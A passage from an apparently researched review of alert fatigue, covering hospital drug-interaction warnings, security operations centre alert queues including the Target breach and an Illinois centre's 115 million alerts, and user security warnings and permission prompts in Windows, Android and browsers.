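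Habituation may still occur with some alerts, such as the trial-recruitment alerts whose response fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Those alerts had started with a much better response than the reminders, so a decline was easier to see. But doctors may also have run out of willing patients, or lost interest in the trial. (Experiments with computer security warnings, where the researcher controls every repetition, measure habituation more directly.)

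Interviews suggest that several of these processes can happen to the same person. Australian junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described recognising an alert by its title, colours or layout and closing it without reading the rest. Many didn't feel fatigued by such alerts, because closing them took no effort. Some began reading alerts again after they changed roles or made a mistake, but the old habit was likely to return, which is typical of habituation. Other doctors in the study complained that alerts took too much effort to interpret.

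### How many overrides are mistakes

To find out whether an override was a mistake, researchers have a doctor or pharmacist read the patient's chart and judge the decision. Poly and colleagues compared 23 studies and found that these judgments vary widely. In one study in the 2006 review, the judges agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override a valid warning. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2018), cited by Alanazi and colleagues, judged only about 60% of overrides in hospital patients to be appropriate.

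*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied 24,849 interaction warnings in primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many of the unimportant warnings, and doctors accepted 40% of the remainder. The researchers examined eight overrides by each of the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode the most warnings, and judged 68% of these overrides appropriate. The drug combinations in the others put patients at risk of a severe fall in blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin. Because the sample came only from the people who overrode the most, the share of inappropriate overrides may be lower across the practices as a whole.

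A hospital study with a stricter test for calling an override a mistake found a much lower rate of mistakes. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 warnings that the software classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88% of them, but pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. A pharmacist may let a doubtful decision pass if the risk is small, while a researcher with a checklist would count it as inappropriate. Both results are consistent with a third study, *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, in which one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The other alerts were either irrelevant or already dealt with by doctors.

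There is less evidence on harm. Three studies in the 2006 review looked for adverse events after overrides and found them in 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of cases. In the study with the 6% rate, accepting the warning would have prevented none of the events. In the study with the 2.5% rate, it would have prevented events in 0.8% of all overrides. A drug can harm a patient even when it was the best choice available, so counting harm after overrides greatly overstates the harm that overrides cause. Comparing appropriate with inappropriate overrides is more informative. Masud and colleagues cite research in which adverse events were six times as likely after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones.

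Showing that useless warnings cause the bad overrides is harder still. The most direct evidence that Ancker and colleagues cite is a chart review of interaction warnings about warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence than an override rate because the reviewers separated bad decisions from good ones, but the study was small and observational.

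Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Half of CDS prescription alert overrides are inappropriate* describes a case that fits the same explanation. A two-year-old boy's record listed an allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics, and staff overrode more than 100 allergy warnings to give him other drugs. When a new allergy warning appeared, they overrode it too and kept giving him an unsuitable drug. His condition worsened and he later died. Each of the first hundred overrides may have been reasonable, but after so many, the staff had learned to disregard warnings about his allergies.

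### Ranking warnings by severity

One remedy is to make serious warnings look and behave differently from minor ones. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared 71,350 warnings from one year at two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One centre ranked its warnings by severity and the other showed them all the same way.

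| Share of warnings that doctors complied with | Ranked | Unranked |
|---|---|---|
| All interaction warnings | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

Compliance with the most severe warnings was 100% at the hospital with ranked warnings partly because it used hard stops for them, which don't let the doctor continue with the order. The moderately severe warnings are a fairer test, and compliance with those was nearly three times as high as at the other hospital. But the study compared the two hospitals at one time, and their doctors, patients or training may also have differed. Paterno and colleagues had no earlier data to show whether compliance rose when the ranking began.

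A severity label alone may even lead doctors to override more warnings. When van der Sijs added the severity level to the text of interaction warnings in Rotterdam, doctors were better informed but overrode more of them. The label may have helped doctors dismiss minor warnings they had previously worried about, which would be an improvement, or they may have stopped reading anything below the top level.

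Labels also lose their meaning if most warnings carry the same one, as happened with the alarms at Milford Haven. In *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, Biady, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed 20 doctors and pharmacists the 20 interaction warnings that appeared most often in an Australian hospital. The drug database classed all 20 warnings as "major-contraindicated". One pharmacist said that seeing "Major" on everything made it seem less important. An anaesthetist described clicking past warnings almost daily because his department's standard drugs for nausea can, in theory, disturb the heart's rhythm. Family doctors, who rarely start such drugs, were the most likely to find the warnings relevant, so a single ranking for the whole health system can't suit both them and anaesthetists.

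### Removing the warnings that nobody needs

A few badly designed alerts often cause a large share of the interruptions. In the study of very severe interaction warnings, half of the warnings were for one combination of two types of anticoagulant. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of them caused nearly half of the overrides. The worst was an instruction for doctors to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home, which staff overrode 99% of the time. It appeared if a doctor opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it, so the fix was to change its timing.

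Warnings about drugs a patient has already received are also obvious candidates for suppression. In Birmingham, 70% of the allergy warnings were for a drug the patient had received before, and 52% of all the warnings were for a drug the patient had received after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy warnings safely.

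In the study's data, prescribers accepted only 1,074 warnings in the year, and 718 of those were for drugs the patient had received before. Suppressing every such warning would remove 70% of the interruptions but also two-thirds of the warnings that prescribers heeded. Some of the 718 may have led to needless changes to safe orders, which the study didn't examine. An earlier dose also doesn't prove that the patient tolerated the drug. If prescribers override almost every warning automatically, the patient may have received the drug the first time because someone ignored a valid warning.

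Doctors may also disagree about which warnings to remove, since a warning that seems obvious to a heart specialist may be new to a surgeon. Van der Sijs asked doctors and pharmacists in Rotterdam whether the hospital could switch off 24 interaction warnings that they often overrode, and found only limited opportunities for doing so safely.

Hospitals that remove warnings often judge the result by the override rate, which can mislead them. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of interaction warnings before a clean-up and 86% afterwards. The rate could have fallen that much even if nobody read the warnings more carefully. Suppose the pharmacists overrode 93 of 100 warnings, and the hospital then removed 50 that they always overrode. They would override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%. The removal would spare them 50 interruptions, but only a study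 of their decisions on the important warnings could show whether safety had improved.

### A block on one pair of drugs

If doctors dismiss warnings too easily, a hospital can make them harder to override. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial that began in August 2006. They chose warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding. When clinicians in one group ordered both drugs, the software blocked the order, and they had to take further steps, usually calling the pharmacy, to override the block. In the other group, a pharmacist warned clinicians of the risk, as was usual practice. The trial included 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

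The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 blocks (57%), about four times the rate under usual practice (20 of 148 orders, or 14%).

After six months, the university's review board stopped the trial. Penn Medicine reported that four patients had not received warfarin or the antibiotic when they needed it, though none came to harm. The delays lasted up to three days. There were 194 blocks in total, so there was about one delay for every 50 blocks.

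The trial's successes included both doctors who switched to a safer antibiotic and doctors who gave up on a drug that their patient needed. The trial was also too small and short to show how many serious bleeds the block prevented, so nobody knows whether it did more good than harm. The hospitals afterwards went back to relying on pharmacists. If a doctor orders both drugs, a pharmacist calls to discuss whether to change the prescription. This takes more of the pharmacists' time, but a pharmacist can listen to the doctor's reasons.

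### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole was also the drug in a 2013 overdose at the University of California, San Francisco. Robert Wachter, a physician there, describes the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). A 16-year-old boy in hospital for a bowel examination normally took one tablet twice a day. He weighed 38.6 kilograms, and the hospital's rules required doctors to order the drug by weight for patients under 40 kilograms. The calculated dose was 193 milligrams and a tablet contained 160, so a pharmacist asked the doctor to enter the order again to match the tablet. She typed 160, but the software was set to milligrams per kilogram, so the order came to 38½ tablets.

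The software warned the doctor and then the pharmacist about the overdose, and both clicked past the warning. Wachter reports that the hospital's pharmacists were getting warnings on nearly half of about 350,000 orders a month, and that a warning about a huge overdose looked much like one about a trivial excess. A robot packed the tablets. The nurse thought the number of tablets was strange, but she knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and the computer confirmed the dose when she scanned the barcode. The boy took all the tablets and had a seizure, but recovered.

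If a doctor and a pharmacist each independently miss one error in 20, they will both miss only one in 400. These reviewers weren't independent, because the doctor was entering an order the pharmacist had asked for, the pharmacist was expecting it, and the nurse relied on both of them. The robot and the barcode scanner compared the tablets only with the order, so they could catch a packing mistake but not a wrong dose. An absolute limit on the dose would have stopped the order when the doctor entered it. It would also be much less risky than the block in Strom's trial, because some patients need warfarin and the antibiotic together, but hardly anyone could need 38 tablets at once.

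## Security operations centres and their alert queues, from 2000

Organisations also rely on a chain of reviewers, called a security operations centre, to watch their networks and machines, investigate suspicious activity and respond to break-ins. Unlike doctors and nurses, these analysts face attackers who can study the alerts and try to avoid or exploit them. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an electronic alarm during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and less likely to take it seriously if he sets it off.

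### From the sensor to the incident team

Suppose an employee's laptop contacts an internet address that criminals have used before. A sensor on the network compares traffic with signatures (patterns from known attacks) and raises an alert when it finds a match. A central system collects this alert along with others from antivirus software, firewalls and server logs. It converts them to one format, links related ones and ranks the results.

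A first-line analyst then opens the case and decides whether the danger is real, often by following a playbook, a list of checks for that kind of alert. She can close the case or escalate it to a senior analyst. If it needs a deeper investigation, incident responders work out what the attacker did and contain the damage. Someone more senior can correct her if she escalates a harmless case, but it's possible that nobody will look again at a real attack she has closed.

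For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 people from seven centres, most of them in the UK. Who could act on an alert depended on who employed the analyst. At one in-house centre, an analyst could ask a manager sitting a metre away. Five of the centres worked for outside customers, and a lead analyst at one of them said the team had no authority to shut down communications. It could only notify the customer, so the case had to wait again for the customer's decision. Some analysts reported almost anything suspicious, because a missed attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. Some centres also judge analysts by how many cases they close, which encourages them to close cases rather than report them.

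Cases also wait until staff come to work. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a 2024 study by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examined the security centre of a supercomputing facility in Illinois, which has nine staff and more than 17,000 users. More attacks began outside office hours than during them, but staff made most discoveries during the working day, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. The centre runs around the clock, with fewer people at night. Staff detected about two-thirds of successful attacks on the day they began, but the investigations that followed took 53 days on average.

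One attack began at 3.42 a.m. in November 2021, when an intruder found a database account with no password. Two minutes later the intruder had downloaded three files, and the server started scanning other organisations' computers. The server set off 1,100 alerts before an analyst noticed and disconnected it at 7.11 a.m. An average machine there produced 0.14 alerts in four hours, so this one should have stood out. Low staffing at night may explain the delay better than alert fatigue.

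### One false alarm in 100,000 events

In a 2000 paper, Axelsson calculated how accurate an intrusion detector would have to be for a single security officer to use it. He imagined a site with a few dozen users, whose computers produced a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

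| False-alarm rate per event | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are true, if the detector catches every intrusion | Share that are true, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

Here too, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. With one false alarm per 100,000 events, improving detection from 70% to 100% raises the share of alerts that are real from 58% to 67%. If the false-alarm rate then rises tenfold, that share falls to 17%.

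Axelsson set a requirement of 70% detection and one false alarm per 100,000 events, and compared published test results with it. Several detectors raised 10 to 1,000 times as many false alarms as the requirement allowed. At those rates, between one alert in ten and one in a thousand would be true. A few detectors came close to the requirement, including the best performer in a large test for the US military's research agency. But that test used simulated traffic, and detection rates fell sharply for unfamiliar attacks.

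Because intrusions are so rare, an event that raises no alert is harmless more than 99.99% of the time, even if the detector is switched off. A lack of alerts therefore can't show that the detector works.

The exact requirement depends on what counts as an event. Axelsson acknowledged that an intruder posing as a legitimate user might leave traces in far more than ten records, which would give the detector more chances to catch him. He was also partly guessing about how people respond to false alarms. Drawing on research on industrial plants, he thought most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. The American air traffic controllers in the later field study showed no such effect when 47% of their alerts were false, though they could also see the aircraft for themselves.

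### The alerts at Target in 2013

In November and December 2013, criminals stole the details of 40 million payment cards and the contact details of up to 70 million customers from Target, a US retail chain. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses. Its account of the alerts relies mainly on a Bloomberg Businessweek article. According to SC Media, the magazine's reporters interviewed more than ten former Target employees and eight people with knowledge of the attack.

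| Date in 2013 | Attackers | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Entered the network, reportedly with a refrigeration contractor's stolen login | |
| 15–30 November | Put card-stealing software on the tills | Antivirus software flagged suspicious activity on a server around 28 November |
| 30 November | Installed software to send the card data out | FireEye, a recently installed detection system, raised urgent alerts about the same server |
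| 2–3 December | Updated that software twice and began sending data out | FireEye raised more urgent alerts |
| 12 December | | The US Department of Justice told Target about the breach |
| 15 December | Lost their foothold in the network | Target removed most of the malicious software |

Target's analysts in Bangalore saw the alerts of 30 November and notified the security team in Minneapolis, according to *Target says it ignored early signs of data breach* (2014). The Minneapolis team took no immediate action. FireEye could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is a common choice, because a false alarm could otherwise disrupt the business. If that was Target's reason, false alarms contributed to the breach by leading Target to leave the decision to people, whether or not those people were tired of alerts.

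*Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes Businessweek's view that the alerts should have been impossible to miss. Businessweek also reported that the alerts began before any card data had left the network, so a prompt response could have prevented the theft.

The evidence that too many alerts caused the failure is thin. The Senate Commerce Committee report says only that staff might have taken the alert for a false alarm if the system raised alerts often, and gives no count. Forrester's *Target Breach*, an outside analyst's commentary, asked how many other alerts the team was getting and suggested that these ones could have been missed among them. A later summary in the AI Incident Database presents that possibility as the reported reason.

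Target first declined to speculate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Target missed important warnings before security breach*, but after the Businessweek article it issued a statement that gave a different explanation. A spokeswoman mentioned the "vast number" of events that Target logs each week, but she also said that the team had evaluated the attackers' activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up, as Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* reported. If so, someone looked at the alerts and misjudged them. Many earlier false alarms could have made that person hasty or sceptical, but so could the alert's generic name, "malware.binary", which gave little idea of what the software did.

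The first-line team did its job by escalating the case, and the failure came afterwards. Target was not obviously short of staff. CRN's *Missed FireEye Alerts Reportedly Warned Of Security Lapse At Target* put its security team at 300 or more, though that doesn't show how many were reviewing alerts that weekend. Showing that alert volume caused the failure would require knowing how many urgent alerts reached Minneapolis that week, how many were true, and how the team handled the rest.

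### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

Alahmadi and colleagues started from conflicting evidence about false positives. In their survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false positives and two disagreed. But analysts whom Kokulu and colleagues had interviewed earlier didn't consider false positives a serious problem.

The interviews suggested that analysts use "false positive" both for false alarms and for what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, many companies knowingly run outdated versions of the programming language Java, and a tool that looks for them will raise an alert every time. The analysts attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers. The 99% in the paper's title was one lead analyst's description of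 a single centre. In the survey, one respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

A more precise detector would remove only the false alarms. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert for an attack on the database because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. A better signature would check whether the words formed part of a command. Alerts about outdated Java would remain even with a better signature, because it couldn't detect that a company had decided to accept the risk.

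Analysts need local knowledge to recognise benign triggers. One team worried about a customer's lack of Friday traffic until it learned about the customer's working week. Another investigated heavy traffic to an outside company that the customer turned out to have just bought. A third looked into strange traffic caused by a new security tool that nobody had told them about, although the networking team sat next to them.

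Analysts may also distrust alerts when they can't see what triggered them, even if most of the alerts are true. One incident responder said he couldn't respect an alert if its manufacturer wouldn't disclose why it had gone off. Without that reason, analysts have to investigate from scratch, and may take no action if they still can't confirm an attack. These are practitioners' own accounts, and the study didn't measure how many real attacks they missed.

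### One centre's 115 million alerts

Yang and colleagues could compare alerts with known attacks. They obtained 115.6 million network alerts that the Illinois centre recorded between April 2018 and July 2022, as well as its reports on successful attacks. With two of the centre's analysts, they sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
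| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks, and the one on the database server in November 2021 accounted for 1,101 of them. The other two attacks produced 13, or about one in every million alerts. A centre's share of true alerts can therefore depend mostly on how many alerts each attack triggers.

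The centre had hired security firms to test its defences, and these firms set off 2.7 million of the benign triggers. Another 2.6 million were unrelated to attacks and mostly reported failures in the logging system. The centre's staff couldn't always recognise harmless activity. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a staff member had set up to test the blocking system and hadn't documented.

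Automated blocking handled 45% of the alerts, which left about 13,800 a day. At a minute per alert, nine people splitting these equally would each have needed more than 25 hours a day. They must have relied on filters and summaries to decide what to look at.

Even so, the monitoring system's alerts led staff to seven of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. In one case, the only relevant alert was one of 24,921 that day. It came from a rule that the centre had written after an earlier intruder used its computers to mine cryptocurrency without setting off an alert. The other four attacks produced no relevant network alerts, and staff learned of them from account holders, other tools or other organisations. In three of those four, the intruder stole login details, took a small amount of data or sent a few fraudulent emails, and such activity is hard to distinguish from normal use.

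So the known failures at this centre were mostly failures of detection. This is evidence against Axelsson's fear that a team will ignore all alerts when very few of them are true. But it comes from 11 attacks at one research facility, and the records would not include an attack that nobody discovered. It also doesn't show how quickly staff responded to each true alert, and the 1,100 alerts from the database server went unanswered for more than three hours.

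### Ways to cut the queue, and what they can hide

Grouping related alerts is the least controversial way to reduce their number. If one attacker scans 200 machines, the Illinois system raises a single alert. But that alert doesn't list the 200 machines, and because of such omissions only 52% of the alerts identified a target. Yang and colleagues recovered many of the missing targets by searching the network's connection logs, which raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000. The centre deletes those logs after two years because they take up so much space, so an investigator who started later could not have done this. Listing the machines in each grouped alert would avoid much of the problem.

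Centres also suppress alerts with known benign causes, for instance by exempting the addresses of their own scanners. An attacker who takes over an exempt machine can scan the network without raising an alert. Axelsson noted that an attacker could also gradually teach software that learns what is normal to treat his activities as ordinary. An exemption can also stay in place after the reason for it has gone, as at Guam, so it needs an owner and an expiry date.

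Another approach is to write better detection rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules created much more work if they relied on indirect signs of an attack, failed to limit repeated alerts or didn't separate successful attacks from failed ones. Broad rules, which aim to catch more variants of an attack, also added work. The study reports that a centre applied these principles and reduced its workload without losing coverage.

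Ignoring failed attacks does lose some early warnings. About a month before he broke into the Illinois database, the intruder had scanned at least 175 machines, including the one he later compromised, on five days, and each scan raised an alert. But it's hard to see how an analyst could have used those five alerts. The centre blocked 721,169 attacking addresses in under two years, and about three-quarters of them were active on only one day. The scans would have been more useful as background to a later alert about the same machine than as separate cases.

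Ranking keeps every alert and puts the most suspicious first. Yang and colleagues scored each machine by the rarity of the types of alert it produced in a day, and all three attacks they could test had unusually high scores. The single alert about cryptocurrency mining scored high because its type was rare. An intruder who set off only common alerts would rank low, and analysts who never reached the bottom of the list would miss the intruder, just as if the alerts had been suppressed.

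Roelofs et al. (2024) had a model combine weak signals from many alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. It found all 592 attacks with only two false alarms, a positive predictive value of 99.7%. This suggests that alerts that are nearly useless on their own can be very informative together. But the test could count only attacks that someone had already identified. The total is also far higher than the 11 successful attacks that the Illinois centre recorded in four years, so the two studies may use different definitions of an attack.

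### When software closes the case

Automated triage goes further than ranking, because software decides what to do with a case and a person may never see it. The Illinois centre's automatic blocking is a simple version, which its designers limited to patterns they were confident about. Yet about 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers, many from security firms' scans. Those errors did little harm there, but the same error rate would be serious if the software disconnected hospital equipment or a shop's tills.

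When Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, only two used tools based on machine learning. Interviewees mentioned frequent false alarms and a lack of past data for training. In 2025 and 2026, security companies were selling language-model agents that can investigate an alert, write up the evidence and close the case if it looks harmless. These agents can also look up local facts that analysts otherwise have to find themselves, such as who owns a machine or whether a test is scheduled, provided that someone has recorded them.

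Overall accuracy is as poor a measure of these agents as it was of doctors' overrides, because software that closed every alert unread at the Illinois centre would be right 99.99% of the time. A buyer needs to know separately the share of harmless cases the agent closes and the share of real attacks it wrongly closes. Yang and colleagues also warn that public test data usually contain far too many attacks, because researchers simulate them over a short period. The data rarely distinguish failed attacks and benign triggers from successful attacks, although analysts find these cases hardest to sort. A system could therefore do well in such a test and still produce far too many false alarms in a real centre.

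A centre can't easily measure missed attacks from its own history either. If an agent had escalated all three attacks in the classified Illinois data, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level.

If people check a random sample of the cases an agent has closed, the sample will rarely contain an attack. Suppose the agent wrongly closed every alert from attacks as quiet as the two that produced 13 of 14.4 million alerts. An analyst who reread 100 closed alerts a day would find one of these alerts about every 30 years. The sample would still be useful for judging the agent's reasoning, because she would find common errors much sooner, such as closing cases without checking who owns the machine.

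Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock argued in 2018 that as automated defences stop more attacks, people may become worse at spotting the ones that get through. In their experiment, volunteers handled 300 simulated work emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, depending on the group. The attacks were most likely to succeed in the group that saw the fewest, which is an example of the prevalence effect. The volunteers were doing clerical work, so professional analysts might do better.

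The effect depends on which alerts the software removes. If it closes benign triggers, attacks make up a larger share of the cases people see. If it handles the obvious attacks and passes on the ambiguous cases, attacks become rarer in the queue and each one is harder to recognise. The Illinois system did both, removing 3.9 million alerts about failed attacks and about 2.5 million benign triggers.

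A centre can learn more by staging attacks on its own network and recording which of the resulting alerts the agent closes. If the agent escalated all of 30 staged attacks, its miss rate for attacks of that kind would probably be below 10%. But real intruders may use methods the testers didn't think of, and the four attacks in Illinois that raised no relevant network alert would never have reached the agent.

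## Security warnings and permission prompts for ordinary users, 2006 to 2022

Most people see security warnings while they are trying to do something else, unlike security analysts, whose job is to look at alerts. A yes-or-no prompt halts the task until the person answers, as a drug-order warning does and a bedside alarm does not. Saying no immediately stops the game from installing or the page from opening, while any harm from saying yes is uncertain and usually comes later. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues suggest in *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings* that people may always pick whichever option lets them carry on working, especially if they don't understand the risk. Someone who pays no attention to a prompt will therefore tend to approve it.

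### Permission prompts in Windows Vista and Android

Microsoft built a permission prompt into Windows Vista, released to businesses in late 2006. Most Windows computers outside large organisations had a single account with full control of the machine, so a program could change system settings without the owner's knowledge. In Vista, the program had to wait for the owner to allow or refuse the change.

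Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the core of the operating system, reported in *User Account Control* that permission prompts appeared in half of all sessions in Vista's first months. A session lasted from logging on to logging off, up to 24 hours. People with full control of their computers approved 89% of the prompts. Many prompts followed something the person had just asked the computer to do, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one.

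By Windows Vista's first major update, the share of sessions with a prompt had fallen to 33%, but the share of prompts that users approved had risen to 91%. If harmless prompts disappear and people keep refusing the risky ones, the approval rate should fall. The rise suggests that people didn't become more selective when they saw fewer prompts, though the mix of requests may also have changed.

The prompts had a clearer effect on programmers. The number of programs and tasks that triggered them fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008, as software companies rewrote programs that had requested full control unnecessarily. Windows itself still caused about 40% of the prompts, and downloading a program often produced two in a row.

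Microsoft worried that people were approving prompts out of habit and missing the critical ones, so it cut the number of prompts again in Windows 7. Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* lists duplicate prompts it merged and tasks that no longer needed approval, such as installing official updates. Microsoft said people would see prompts 29% less often, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*. Microsoft also tested new prompt designs, with which 83% of participants could explain why they were seeing a prompt. Fathi didn't report whether the participants made better decisions.

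Before installing an app, Android users in 2012 saw a list of everything it wanted access to, and they could refuse an item only by not installing the app. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed. The laboratory group was small and the survey relied on people's own reports, but the two methods agreed closely. The results don't show fatigue, however, because there is no sign that people had ever read the lists.

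### Twenty-five million browser warnings

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to 25.4 million real warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Some warnings were about sites that spread malicious software, and others were about phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords or other information. Certificate warnings appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just set up the certificate incorrectly.

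| Share of warnings that people clicked past | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back in five of the six cases, so people do not always ignore warnings. But in earlier laboratory studies, 55% to 80% of participants clicked past an older Firefox certificate warning. In one of those studies, though, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

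Differences in accuracy may explain part of the variation. Both browsers based their malware and phishing warnings on a Google list that was almost always right, whereas many certificate warnings were false. People were most likely to click past certificate warnings, as would be expected if they reasonably gave less weight to less reliable warnings.

People clicked past certificate warnings twice as often in Chrome as in Firefox, and differences in the warnings' accuracy can't easily explain the gap. Firefox's warning may have looked more alarming, because it showed a policeman and had the word "untrusted" in its title. Chrome also didn't let people past certificate warnings at all on some important sites, including Google and PayPal. Akhawe and Felt left those warnings out of the comparison, and they estimated that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

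Firefox also saved a person's decision, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one site and clicked through to another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Firefox's rate for certificate warnings came from only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people testing unreleased versions.

Google later produced better evidence that a warning's design affects whether people heed it. In a field experiment, a new certificate warning that made the safe choice more prominent raised the share of people who heeded it by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released the new warning in Chrome, that share rose from 37% to 62%. People still didn't understand the warning well, so the design changed their behavior more than their understanding. It would also steer them away from a harmless site with a faulty certificate.

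Some of Akhawe and Felt's results look like alert fatigue. Chrome users clicked past the most common certificate error 81.8% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. They clicked past 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates, which were less common, and took about a second longer. Familiarity could explain the difference, but a warning about an expired certificate may also be more surprising, because it often appears on a site that worked the day before.

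### Repeated warnings in a brain scanner and on a phone

Researchers at Brigham Young University separated the effect of repetition from other differences between warnings, which browser records can't do, by choosing which warnings people saw and how often. In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) scanned the brains of 25 people as they viewed repeated warnings. The response in regions related to attention weakened less for warnings that changed in appearance than for conventional ones. A second experiment used mouse movements as an indirect measure of attention, tracking 80 people on their own computers, and also found less habituation to the changing warnings.

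In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed 15 people through a working week. Each day, participants lay in a scanner and rated the severity of 40 warnings, each shown four times. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others turned red, gained a symbol, jiggled or grew larger. The researchers added new images each day to separate habituation from tiredness.

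People's eyes settled on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Within each day's session, attention to the changing warnings fell about a third more slowly than attention to unchanging ones. Habituation would produce this pattern, but Ancker and colleagues had found little sign of it in doctors' responses to reminders.

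A person might glance at a familiar warning and still make the right choice, so Vance and colleagues also tested decisions in the field. For three weeks, 102 students installed and reviewed three apps each weekday on their own Android phones. The researchers told them not to install any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. The students saw about five permission warnings a day, roughly a third of which included a risky permission.

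At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps, whichever type of warning they saw. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings changed refused 76%. Changing the warnings' appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last for months, and the researchers needed 16 designs to keep the warnings looking new for three weeks.

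Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned to treat the warnings as false alarms (a cry-wolf effect). Vance and colleagues reply that installing a risky app was equally harmless in both groups. That answers the objection for the 21-point difference between the groups, but not for the 11-point fall among students who saw changing warnings, which habituation, the cry-wolf effect or boredom with the task could each explain.

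*The Fog of Warnings* combines two field experiments with brain imaging to show that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, and reports that this may happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was smaller when security warnings looked distinct or required a different way of responding. Removing needless security prompts may therefore achieve little if the phone keeps showing notifications that look the same. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users, who received nearly 26 notifications a day on average.

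### Forcing people to look at the deciding line

A new colour or a jiggle may make people look at a warning again, but it doesn't show them which line should decide their answer. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested ways to draw attention to that line in *Your Attention Please* (2013). In one design, a yellow highlight spread from the "yes" option to the line. Others revealed the line letter by letter, or made people drag the mouse across it or type it out. People couldn't choose "yes" until they had waited or completed the action, but they could choose "no" at any time.

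To create habituation quickly, the researchers paid online workers to answer the same prompt as many times as they could in five minutes. The highlighted line at first showed only how many prompts they had dismissed, then changed to an instruction to click "no". With an ordinary prompt, 14% of people obeyed the first time the instruction appeared. With the designs that forced attention, the share ranged from 43% to 73%, and was highest when people had to type out the line. With yellow text on a black background, a style borrowed from printed warnings, only 15% obeyed.

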